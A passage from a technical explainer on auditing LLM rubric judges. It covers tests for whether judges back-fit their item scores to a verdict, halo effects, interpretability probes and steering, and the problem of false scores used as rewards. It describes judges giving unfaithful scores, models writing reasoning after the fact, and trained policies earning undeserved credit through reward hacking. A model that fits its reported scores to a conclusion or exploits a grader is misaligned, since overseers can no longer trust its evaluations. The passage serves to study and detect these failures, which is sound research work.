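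| Reheating advice removed | −1.60 | −1.20 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −1.2 |
| Sentences garbled | −1.07 | −0.80 | −0.53 | −0.27 | −0.8 |
| Rude remarks added | −0.53 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.4 |

A faithful judge would have −4 for the criterion each edit targets and 0 for all the others. Here, rude remarks lower the accuracy score four times as much as the tone score. A real judge is unlikely to produce these exact numbers, but if it mainly fits its scores to a verdict, the rows would still look alike. We could then tell from the item scores how bad an edit was, but not what it damaged.

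Halo produces similar rows, so it helps to repeat the edits with isolated scoring. Suppose the wrong storage time lowers all four scores in the joint output. If it lowers only accuracy when the judge scores each criterion alone, scoring them together caused the spread. If the other scores fall in isolation too, the cause may be halo, overlapping criteria or a careless edit.

Detecting small changes in a score takes many edited pairs. If a score varies between calls with a standard deviation of 1, and the variations are independent, the average change over 50 pairs has a standard error of √2/√50, or 0.2. Fifty pairs are therefore enough to detect a fall of 0.53 in tone but not one of 0.13.

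### What judges have done when researchers edited the text

An early table of this kind comes from Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*. They designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality, and had GPT-4 apply them to 1,000 short texts such as summaries. GPT-3.5 then scored the originals and the edited copies on 11 criteria, one at a time. Some of the average falls were:

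| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Swapped sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Deleted a sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Contradicted the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |

Swapping or removing sentences barely changed the judge's scores, even on the criteria those edits were meant to damage. A contradiction lowered every score, and the grammaticality score fell three quarters as much as the non-contradiction score, although the grammar was fine. GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably, but it was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged.

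Back-fitting to a total can't explain these results, since each call covered one criterion. The researchers think the models apply default ideas of quality whatever the criterion. Spelling mistakes and contradictions still had much the same effect when the researchers left the criterion blank. Telling the models to judge only by the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mostly of historical interest, but they show that a flaw can affect scores on several criteria for reasons other than back-fitting.

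*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) edited 508 papers accepted by ICLR, a machine learning conference. The edits exaggerated a paper's contribution, removed technical details to make it less sound, or added typos and disorder to worsen its presentation. GPT-4o reviewed the original and edited versions, giving each three item scores from 1 to 4. None of these scores changed by more than 0.03 on average under any of the edits.

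The researchers highlight the papers with missing technical details, where the soundness score did not fall significantly but the presentation score did. They interpret this as the judge penalizing the wrong quality. However, the average fall in presentation rounds to 0.00, and leaving out details may well make a paper harder to follow. The stronger finding is that the judge's scores hardly changed, so an auditor who checked only whether unrelated scores stayed the same would have approved the judge.

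In the same experiments, GPT-4o also read each paper with its original reviews and the authors' reply, and gave only an overall score out of 10. Damaging the paper's contribution raised this score by 0.34 points, damaging its soundness by 0.36 and damaging its presentation by 0.32. These similar rises suggest a common cause. GPT-4o wrote the edits itself, so it may have given higher scores to text it had rewritten. A control edit, in which GPT-4o rewrote the paper without damaging it, could have tested this.

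The judge in Bagaria and colleagues' study of rubric artifacts reacted to many edits, but often in the wrong direction. It correctly passed the response written to meet the criterion and failed the other in 37.7% of pairs, reversed the two in 17.8%, passed both in 21.7% and failed both in 22.7%. (The paper's text gives 39.6% as the share of pairs in which the judge's answer stayed the same, but its counts give 44.4%.) An auditor who counted any change as sensitivity would have rated the judge sensitive in 55.5% of pairs.

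In the same counts, the judge passed 59.4% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those written to violate it, so its scores were only weakly linked to the evidence. Some of the reversals may be random, because the paper's listed settings include sampling at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's answers vary between runs. Repeating each call would have separated random reversals from stable ones. The judge also scored only one criterion per call, so the experiment tests whether the score for the edited criterion changes, but not whether other scores change with it.

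### Edits that damage more than one quality

Damaging only one quality of a response is hard. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) describes essays that Llama 3.3 70B degraded on one quality at a time, with instructions to leave the others unchanged. The copy with spelling and punctuation mistakes also lost the capital letters at the start of sentences, which a judge might reasonably count against grammar.

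In the rice illustration, replacing the right storage time with a wrong one also removes information that a complete answer needs, so the judge might be right to lower the completeness score. Adding a wrong sentence while keeping the right one avoids that problem, but it makes the answer contradict itself and therefore less clear.

A pair of responses can be a good test of one criterion but useless for testing the whole table of item scores. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) makes training pairs that keep the request and the criterion the same and change only the response. In one pair, a refusal replaces a response containing illegal instructions. This clearly tests a safety criterion, but the two responses also differ in completeness and probably in tone.

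The human scores in step 3 are the main protection. Hu and colleagues recruited 40 annotators and had four of them assess each text in a sample. When the criteria were defined in detail, the annotators' judgments of which ones an edit affected matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. An auditor can subtract the change in the human scores from the change in the judge's scores and examine the difference. Using several versions of each edit also helps, because the versions are unlikely to all have the same side effect.

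### Isolated scores that are still wrong

The isolation test uses the isolated score as a reference, but the judge still reads the whole response and can form a general impression of it. Sunkavalli tried scoring each criterion in a separate call with six of the cheaper essay judges. The median residual correlation, used to measure halo, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six judges. Some halo remained even though the judges could not see their other scores.

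Isolated scores aren't reliably closer to human ones either. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison of twelve judges, scoring each criterion in a separate call lowered average agreement with human preferences by 0.2 points on a 100-point measure when the judges gave only their answers. When they also wrote reasons, agreement fell by 3.0 points and every judge did worse. The reasons written in separate calls were twice as long, but human reasons supported them less often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reached the same main conclusions whether judges scored the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time, including that different judges tend to make the same mistakes.

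Training can also make back-fitted scores habitual. Suppose a coherence reward has repeatedly reinforced a 7 for accuracy on smooth but wrong answers because a 7 fitted the high verdict. The judge may then give a 7 even when an auditor asks only about accuracy. It would pass the isolation test because its isolated and joint scores would agree. Comparing its isolated scores with those it gave before training, or with experts' scores, could expose the problem. The editing test could also expose it, if correcting the storage time did not raise the accuracy score.

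SARA carries the same risk because it trains the joint analysis to resemble the isolated one. If the isolated analysis already reflects a halo effect, SARA preserves it. The researchers acknowledge that isolated judgments can be wrong and that related criteria sometimes provide useful context.

### Criteria that overlap in meaning

The scores for some criteria should change together. Hu and colleagues arranged their criteria as a tree, in which fluency includes grammaticality, and faithfulness includes both non-contradiction and the absence of invented facts. A spelling mistake should therefore lower the scores for both fluency and grammaticality. An auditor who expected only one score to change would wrongly fault the judge.

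Experts' scores show such overlaps too. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely expert scores for different criteria agreed on the same summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement. Coherence and relevance agreed at 0.52, and consistency and fluency at 0.43, while the other pairs were slightly negative. In a judge based on Gemma 3, coherence and relevance relied on the most similar internal features, but the judge's scores agreed most for coherence and fluency. Scores that move together therefore don't reliably show which criteria a judge confuses internally.

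Overlap between criteria can also produce legitimate differences between isolated and joint scores. A judge asked only about clarity might take a point off the rice answer for being curt, because the prompt has no other criterion that covers curtness. If tone is also on the list, the judge can take the point off there instead. The joint scores are then better, and the difference is due to neither back-fitting nor distraction. The auditor can prevent much of this by stating the limits of each criterion, such as telling the judge to ignore politeness when scoring clarity, and using the same wording in the isolated and joint prompts.

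## Testing whether the judge decides before it scores

Editing a response can show that an item score reacts to the wrong things, but not whether the judge settled on a verdict before it wrote the score. To test that, an auditor can keep the response the same and change something that should affect only the verdict, or something that should affect neither the verdict nor the item scores. Faithful decomposition, back-fitting and halo then predict different results.

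### Changing the weights

Giving clarity more weight should change the verdict on the rice answer but not its accuracy score, because the storage time is still just as wrong. Suppose the auditor changes the weights from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. A faithful judge keeps its scores of 3, 6, 8 and 4, so its verdict rises from 5.0 to 6.9. A back-fitting judge keeps its verdict of 8, so it has to change its usual scores of 7, 9, 10 and 5, which would now total 9.1.

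The table adds a third set of weights and assumes, as the toy model did, that the back-fitting judge makes the smallest change to the honest scores that reaches 8:

| Weights (invented illustration) | Faithful | Back-fitting | Complete halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3, 6, 8, 4; verdict 5.0 | 7, 9, 10, 5; verdict 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8; verdict 8 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 3, 6, 8, 4; verdict 6.9 | 3.2, 6.2, 9.5, 4.2; verdict 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8; verdict 8 |
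| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3, 6, 8, 4; verdict 3.9 | 8.5, 6.8, 8.8, 4.8; verdict 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8; verdict 8 |

The back-fitting judge's accuracy score for one unchanged answer ranges from 3.2 to 8.5, because the judge inflates whichever item counts most. The third set of weights is worth including because it moves the honest total away from 8. With the second set, the faithful and back-fitted verdicts differ by only 1.1 points, which random variation could hide.

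A judge with a milder halo might give 6, 7, 9 and 6. It would keep those scores and change its verdict, as a faithful judge would. A judge that has learned to give smooth answers 7, 9, 10 and 5 out of habit would also keep its scores, and its verdict would rise to 9.1. The test can therefore detect a judge that is currently fitting its scores to a verdict, but it can't establish that the scores rest on evidence.

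Two extra checks make the result easier to interpret. First, the auditor gives the judge four made-up scores and asks only for their weighted total, to check that it uses the new weights. Second, the auditor asks for a verdict without item scores under each set of weights, because the weights may change the verdict itself. A judge might reasonably rate a smooth answer higher when clarity counts for 70%, and a back-fitting judge would then choose item scores that total perhaps 8.5 instead of 8.

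### Planting a false sign of quality

The auditor can also add a cue that makes the answer seem better or worse overall without changing its content. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with such cues on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Some cues left the answer's wording unchanged, such as a "GPT-4:" label in front of it, or a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful or that the author had carefully revised it. Scores shifted, and unfavourable cues lowered them sharply.

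Those judges gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, so the experiment did not test whether a cue spreads to unrelated items. In a rubric judge, a faithful score for accuracy or clarity should ignore the reviewers' note. If the note raises the judge's overall impression by 1 point, halo raises each item by about 1. Back-fitting with the original weights raises accuracy by 1.33, completeness by 1, clarity by 0.67 and tone by 0.33. These patterns are hard to tell apart in noisy scores, but the auditor can repeat the test with the weights that favour clarity. Back-fitting would then raise clarity by 1.35 and each other item by 0.19, while halo would still raise every item by about 1.

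The auditor should test an item the judge can check for itself, such as whether the answer explains reheating. Accuracy is a worse choice because, if the judge can't tell whether a storage time is right, the approval of 92% of reviewers is weak but real evidence that it is, and a slightly higher accuracy score would be reasonable. A neutral note of the same length serves as a control. The auditor should also try an unfavourable cue, because such cues had large effects and because a score already near 10 has little room to rise.

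### Changing the output order

The auditor can ask for the same scores in three formats: items followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by items, and items with no verdict or weights. A faithful judge should give 3, 6, 8 and 4 each time. If the judge has a halo effect, its item scores should stay high in all three. A back-fitting judge should inflate its item scores most reliably after it has written a verdict of 8, and least when it has no verdict to match.

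The format without a verdict is a useful addition to the isolation test because it removes only the verdict and weights and keeps all the criteria together. The isolation test scores each criterion alone, which removes both the verdict and the other criteria, so a change in the scores could come from either. After thousands of training examples that asked for a verdict, the judge may still score as if one will follow, so unchanged scores do not rule out back-fitting.

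Asking for the verdict first gives results that are harder to interpret, because a judge that normally works through the criteria in writing has to do so silently or guess. If its scores then follow the guess, the auditor learns that the judge can back-fit, but not whether it does so in its usual format.

Writing the items first doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow from them either. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges factual claims and the relevant evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, they chose a side in 21 to 48% of cases. Having each judge list the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges. For GPT-5.6 Terra, they fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but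 it also reported conflicts more often where the dataset has none (20% of cases, up from 9%).

Of the 27 one-sided verdicts that GPT-5.6 Terra still gave, 18 went against evidence it had just listed, as did 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33. Some of these verdicts may be sound, because a judge can list evidence and reasonably decide that it is weak. The labels are also uncertain. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims, and they never both identified the same claim as a conflict that the verdict should preserve. Still, the judges often contradicted their own lists. A coherence constraint would discourage that, but a judge could comply by leaving the conflicting evidence off the list.

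### Overwriting a score

An auditor can also change an item score in the judge's output and have the judge write the verdict again. If the auditor replaces a 3 for accuracy with a 9 and the verdict rises from 5.0 to 7.4, the verdict seems to depend on the accuracy score.

After coherence training, a verdict that follows an edited item score is weak evidence that the judge scores before it decides, because the training has taught it to calculate the verdict from the scores. Suppose a back-fitting judge gives scores of 7, 9, 10 and 5, having chosen the 7 to reach a verdict of 8. If the auditor changes the 7 to a 3, this judge will also recalculate and report 6.4, because all four scores are now fixed and it only has to add them up. The test is informative mainly when the verdict does not follow the edit, since that shows that the judge hasn't learned the constraint or abandons it under pressure.

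Even models without such training can follow altered reasoning when they did not need the original reasoning to reach their answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) asked five small models whether sentences contained anachronisms. Replacing a model's written reasoning with an ellipsis changed its answer in only 2 to 14% of cases, while replacing it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed the model's answer in 52 to 78%. An auditor who ran only the second test would have concluded that the answers normally depended on the reasoning.

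A better version overwrites the first score and lets the judge write everything after it:

| Judge (invented illustration) | Usual output | Output after the auditor sets accuracy to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3, 6, 8, 4; verdict 5.0 | 9, 6, 8, 4; verdict 7.4 |
| Back-fitting | 7, 9, 10, 5; verdict 8 | 9, 8, 8, 4; verdict 8 |
| Halo | 8, 8, 8, 8; verdict 8 | 9, 8, 8, 8 or higher; verdict 8.4 or higher |

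The back-fitting judge now has more points for accuracy than it needs, so it has to lower other scores to compensate. A higher accuracy score doesn't justify lowering completeness, clarity and tone all at once. If those scores rise instead, the judge is probably treating the 9 as a sign that the answer is good, as in the halo effect.

### What internal activations can establish

The tests so far need only the judge's output. With access to the model itself, an auditor can look for a verdict before the judge writes any scores. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input:

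P(high verdict) = σ(u·h + c)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one point in the text, σ turns the result into a probability, and training chooses u and c to fit examples with known outcomes. The judge itself doesn't change. The list u is also a direction in the space of activations, which researchers can use for interventions:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result establishes |
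|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Predicts the verdict from activations with a probe | Information about the verdict is present at that point |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of u to the activations | A push in that direction can change the output |
| Ablation | Removes a direction or component | The output changes without it |
| Patching | Copies activations from a run on a different input | The copied activations carry a difference that affects the output |

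Decoding is the weakest of these. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes on activations from just before a judge chose between two responses, to predict whether it would choose the other one if their order were swapped. On 534 pairs, the probes reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.85 for four small judges and beat a combination of simple clues, including the judge's stated confidence and the response lengths. The judge did not need to work out its choice in the other order, so the probes may have picked up something related, such as how evenly matched the responses were. Shaik and colleagues also say that their results do not show that the judge uses the information.

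Patching can measure how much of a change in the output passes through one place. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, use

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An auditor could apply this to the edited rice answer. Suppose the judge scores tone 6 when the storage time is right and 4 when it is wrong, although the tone is the same. The auditor runs the judge on the wrong version, but copies in the activations from the run on the correct version where the judge writes its accuracy score. If the tone score rises to 5.5, the effect is (5.5 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.75, so most of the drop in the tone score passes through what the judge wrote about accuracy. If the tone score stays at 4, the wrong storage time affects it by another path, such as a general impression of the answer.

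### Answers that models settle before they reason

Cox and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that language models can settle on an answer early. They tested two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe used the activations at the last token before the model began to reason. Its direction was the average activation in runs that ended in "yes" minus the average in runs that ended in "no".

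| Task | AUC of the probe, five models | Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% and 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% and 88.6% |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% and 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% and 89.6% |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. This fits the idea that models use written reasoning to work out answers they can't reach immediately. A rubric judge might likewise have a verdict before it scores a smooth answer about rice, but not before it scores a long proof.

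The researchers then steered the models towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and was always more effective than a push of the same size in a random direction. Random pushes also changed some answers, at rates approaching the 50% expected from a model that is guessing.

Many of the steered models' answers were incoherent, but others contained one of two kinds of error. In confabulation, the model invented a premise for its new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. A coherence constraint would penalise non-entailment, because the reasons and the conclusion disagree, but it would not penalise confabulation. A back-fitting judge does something similar to confabulation when it gives a wrong storage time a 7.

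But Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token, including those in which it stated its answer, so some of the effect may come from changing the final words directly rather than any earlier decision. On GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe did much worse on most tasks. Steering that model had almost no effect even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was still above 0.9. A probe can evidently predict an answer in advance from a direction that doesn't control what the model eventually says. Many current judges also reason at length, so the results for this model may apply to them better than the results for the other five.

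### Present, able to change the verdict, or used

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studies 64 open models and distinguishes three claims about a signal inside a judge: that it is present, so a probe can decode it; that intervening on it can change the verdict; and that the judge actually used it to reach that verdict. The paper establishes the first two and leaves the third open.

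To test the first claim, they used LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the better-looking response is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on their activations reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9%, so the probes might have learned to detect little more than length. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained some information about which response was better that their verdicts did not reflect.

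For the second claim, they intervened on 41 of the judges. Patching could typically change the verdict starting 58% of the way through the network's layers, but the verdict became directly readable only at about 91%. How early a patch could change a judge's verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict. A signal's presence and its influence therefore need separate tests. A common shortcut for estimating which components matter also agreed only weakly with the effects of disabling them.

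When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, in the last tenth of the layers, and reading the activations was no more accurate than reading the score. Results from pairwise judges may therefore not carry over to rubric judges. These figures also don't settle whether a rubric judge decides before it scores, because they show the layer where the decision forms, not the point in the text. The model passes through all its layers for every token it writes, so a decision can form in the last layers and still come before the first item score, or form in the middle layers while the judge is writing its final verdict.

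Vasava and Jiang also found stages in the layers of a judge. They examined Themis and Prometheus, two judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for evaluation. Each rated news summaries from 1 to 5, before and after GPT-4o had inserted a single error such as a wrong name, number or verb tense. The early layers registered the error at the altered word. Attention up to about layer 15 of 32 compared that word with the surrounding text or the article and passed the result to the point where the judge writes its rating. Later layers assembled the rating, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and 25 in Prometheus. Themis's base model, which had not been trained as a judge, showed a similar route, but its stages were less clearly separated.

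This is encouraging for the evidence link, since the ratings responded to specific errors through an orderly process. But the researchers kept only the cases where the rating changed, so they examined only errors that the judges had detected. Neither judge gave item scores, so the study cannot show whether an error in a name would affect an accuracy score directly or through an overall rating.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) offers a hint about the second possibility. In five open models, a small set of components contributed to judgments on tasks as different as grammar, similarity and restaurant reviews. The models used the same components for 1-to-5 ratings and yes-or-no answers, and separate components near the end of the network turned the result into the requested format. Disabling the shared components ruined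 the judgments. In four of the models, it did no more damage to factual knowledge than disabling an equal number of random components, and often much less.

If a rubric judge derived all its item scores from one shared signal of this kind, that signal would be the common cause of the halo effect. But Feldhus and colleagues compared tasks and formats, not several criteria for one response, so a shared component might still carry a separate result for each criterion.

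Steering could test this more directly. Xu, Li and colleagues found directions in three judges' activations that corresponded to the cues they had planted. Adding such a direction while the judge read an ordinary answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. An auditor could add the direction for "reviewers liked this" to a rubric judge's activations and record which item scores rise, repeating the test with more than one set of weights.

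### A forecast or a commitment

Even if a probe correctly predicts a verdict of 8 before the rice judge writes anything, the judge may not have decided yet. The probe may have found only a forecast. By then the judge has read the whole answer, including the wrong storage time, and even a faithful judge's activations could contain enough information to predict where its scoring will lead. The judge has committed to the 8 only if that early verdict constrains its later scores, rather than changing when they turn out differently.

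*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a small example in which an early reading did not always match the final answer. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car, and the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the likely answer just before the recommendation. The reading was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk", but also in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive", the right answer. On unrelated text, the oracle chose "walk" only 17% of the time.

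If the readings are right, the model leaned towards walking and sometimes changed its mind. But the readings were much the same whatever the outcome, so they may reflect associations with the question rather than a decision. Six runs are also very few, and the oracle's accuracy depends on how the question is worded. When the activations included the written answer "walk", the oracle got 2 of 16 right with an open question and 11 of 16 with a question that named both options.

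The most useful cases for an auditor are those in which the early reading and the evidence disagree. This requires some care in training the probe. A probe trained to predict the final verdict will rarely disagree with it, and many of the disagreements will be the probe's own mistakes. It is better to train it on what the judge says when asked for a verdict alone. The auditor then selects new responses with an early reading far from the total of the isolated item scores, and calculates

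pull of the early verdict = (final verdict − isolated total) / (early reading − isolated total)

If the early reading is 8 and the isolated total is 5.0, a final verdict of 5.3 is 10% of the way from the isolated total to the early reading. This suggests that the early reading was a forecast that scoring overturned. A final verdict of 7.7 is 90% of the way. Answers with a flaw that is easy to miss at first suit this test well, such as one giving a storage time that looks right until the judge adds up two steps.

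A high figure would not show whether the early verdict caused the scores or merely had the same cause. An auditor can test this by steering the early signal and stopping before the judge writes its first score. If the judge still gives 3, 6, 8 and 4, the signal only predicted the scores. If the scores rise, the signal has some effect on them, and repeating the test with different weights would show whether they rise together or in whatever proportions the total requires. Cox and colleagues leave to future work a similar experiment in which steering stops before the final answer.

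### Why the verdict's probability reveals little

The probabilities that a judge assigns to each possible next token might show how close it came to a different verdict. Xu used them on the fact-checking task to see whether "conflicting" had been a serious candidate when a judge chose a side on conflicting evidence.

In the first attempt, the judge had to answer with a single letter. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and word fragments. The letters for the other verdicts had log probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in ten billion.

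The second attempt measured the probability of the verdict word in the judge's normal output. Over 279 responses, about half of them to claims labelled as conflicting, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. The judge chose a side on 57 of the conflicting claims, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens in those cases. The judge wrote its reasoning first, so by the time it reached the verdict it was only repeating a conclusion it had already stated. In a different test, Xu had asked judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that it did for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side. A negligible probability for the right verdict therefore doesn't mean that the judge can't recognise the reason for it.

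The problem is worse for a rubric judge with coherence training. After scores of 3, 6, 8 and 4, a verdict of 5 will have a probability close to 1 whether the scores came from evidence, a halo effect or a target. The probabilities at the first item score are more useful, provided the judge hasn't already discussed the answer at length. Suppose the judge gives accuracy a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 4.6. If moving weight away from accuracy changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the expected score falls to 3.8. The judge would most likely write a 3 both times, so an auditor who looked only at the written scores could miss the effect.

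Such small shifts are meaningful only if everything else stays the same, including the service that runs the model. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with identical prompts and settings meant to remove randomness, 62 of 279 verdicts differed.

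## Keeping item scores tied to their own evidence

Repairing a judge that back-fits its item scores requires human labels, extra computation or some loss of accuracy in its verdicts. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how the scores will be used. The case for it is strongest when they serve as a reward for another model, because that model learns whatever earns a high score, even if the score is undeserved.

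### What a false item score does as a reward

Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train a chatbot to answer questions about rice, with the judge's weighted total as the reward. The chatbot produces two answers, a smooth one with the wrong storage time and a plain one with the right time. The smooth answer deserves 3 for accuracy, but the judge gives it 7:

| Answer (invented illustration) | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Total |
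|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and wrong, honest score | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Smooth and wrong, false accuracy score | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Plain and right | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6.3 |

Training makes the plain answer more likely if the score is accurate, and the wrong answer more likely if it is false. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so with only two answers, a lead of 0.3 counts as much as a lead of 1.3.

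The chatbot receives 1.6 points for accuracy it lacks, which leaves little reward for becoming accurate. Correcting the storage time should raise the accuracy score from 3 to 8, which adds 2.0 points to the total. If the judge already gives a 7, the same correction adds only 0.4. A false accuracy score can also defeat a safeguard, because a rule that caps the total when accuracy is below 5 would apply to a 3 but not to a 7.

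Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a model earns such undeserved credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B marking each criterion as met or not. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated

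false share = weight of new credits that three stronger judges all reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini, the false share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, since false credits make up a larger share of new credits once a model stops improving. But between steps 200 and 450, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench.

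These judges gave no overall verdict and had no coherence training, so their errors weren't back-fitting. Their most common error was giving credit for meeting only part of a criterion. A model trained on back-fitted scores would also have an incentive to exploit scoring mistakes, though the mistakes might be different.

Accurate item scores don't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. When the three stronger judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct and much less concise, and about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for including something.

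### Human labels for some of the items

When people score an item without seeing a verdict, their scores give the judge a target that doesn't depend on one. Labelling all four criteria for 1,000 rice answers takes 4,000 expert judgments, while accuracy alone takes 1,000. Accuracy is the best place to start because it has the largest weight.

A small sample of expert labels can measure a judge's bias but is probably not enough to train it away. If the differences between the judge's accuracy scores and the experts' have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 labels would estimate the average inflation with a standard error of 0.2 points. Training can take far more labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels for 58,224 criteria to train a judge of answers to questions about images. On criteria that code could not check, the judge's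 share of correct scores rose from 77.0% to 93.1%. Several frontier models supplied the labels for both training and testing, so these figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

Rewarding reasons on only part of the data worked badly for Wang, Wang and colleagues, so it may be safer to train a separate item scorer on the labelled items and set some labels aside for audits.

### Scoring the items before the preference is known

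A stronger model can label items more cheaply than people can, but it should not have access to the verdict that the scores are meant to support. Kan and colleagues' teacher model had that access. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, a system designed to avoid this problem.

Liu and Wang's teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes criteria from the user's request without seeing any response. It then scores two responses in separate runs, without knowing which one people preferred. Software then compares the totals with the human preference and discards the pair if the totals tie or disagree with it. Two small models, both starting from Qwen3.5-4B, learn to imitate the remaining examples, one by writing criteria and the other by scoring responses. Liu and Wang call this label-blind distillation because the preference labels are used only to filter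 the teacher's finished outputs.

For example, the software would discard the pair of the original rice answer and the one that asks for personal data, because the second would score higher if judged honestly. The teacher couldn't falsify the scores to keep the pair, because it isn't shown which answer people preferred.

The method discarded 11,078 of 41,388 pairs, about 74% of them because the totals favoured the wrong response. In some of these, the criteria probably missed something important, and the student models never learn from those pairs. If the teacher's scores contain random errors, the filter also introduces some bias, because a pair is more likely to pass when the errors favour the preferred response. Liu and Wang limited this effect by sampling each pair only once. A developer who kept sampling until the totals matched the preference would keep many more pairs with such errors.

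### Keeping the verdict's reward away from the item scorer

ReVeR's judge learns only by imitation. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards the system for ranking the preferred response higher, but it updates only the model that writes the criteria. The preference reward therefore can't teach the judge to choose scores that produce the rewarded ranking, although it can change which criteria the judge scores.

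A developer training one model to write both the item scores and the verdict could compute separate advantages, using only item labels for the item tokens and only verdict labels for the verdict tokens. But the same network produces both, so an update meant for the verdict could still change the item scores.

Freezing a separate item scorer before training on verdicts prevents that training from changing the item scores to fit the verdicts. This is equivalent to sequential training in a concept bottleneck model, which made Koh and colleagues' bird classifier less accurate than joint training did. A frozen scorer also leaves some gaps between item scores and verdicts that training can't close, unless the rubric has an "other considerations" item. The developer can at least learn from those gaps that the label, the item list or the item scorer needs attention.

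### Evidence that software can check

Another fix is to require evidence for each item score. ReVeR's judge can run short Python programs to check requirements such as word limits. In one test, a user asked for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. Response A had 16 and response B had 13. ReVeR's judge counted the p's with a program and, in all six runs, preferred A, as the experts had.

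Liu and Wang gave the same pair to the pairwise judge that Xu, Liu and colleagues had trained on preferences. It preferred B in all six runs. With A shown first, it wrote that only B had enough p's. With the order reversed, it wrote that neither had enough but B came closer. Its assessment of B changed while its verdict stayed the same, which could be back-fitting or miscounting, since language models are bad at counting letters.

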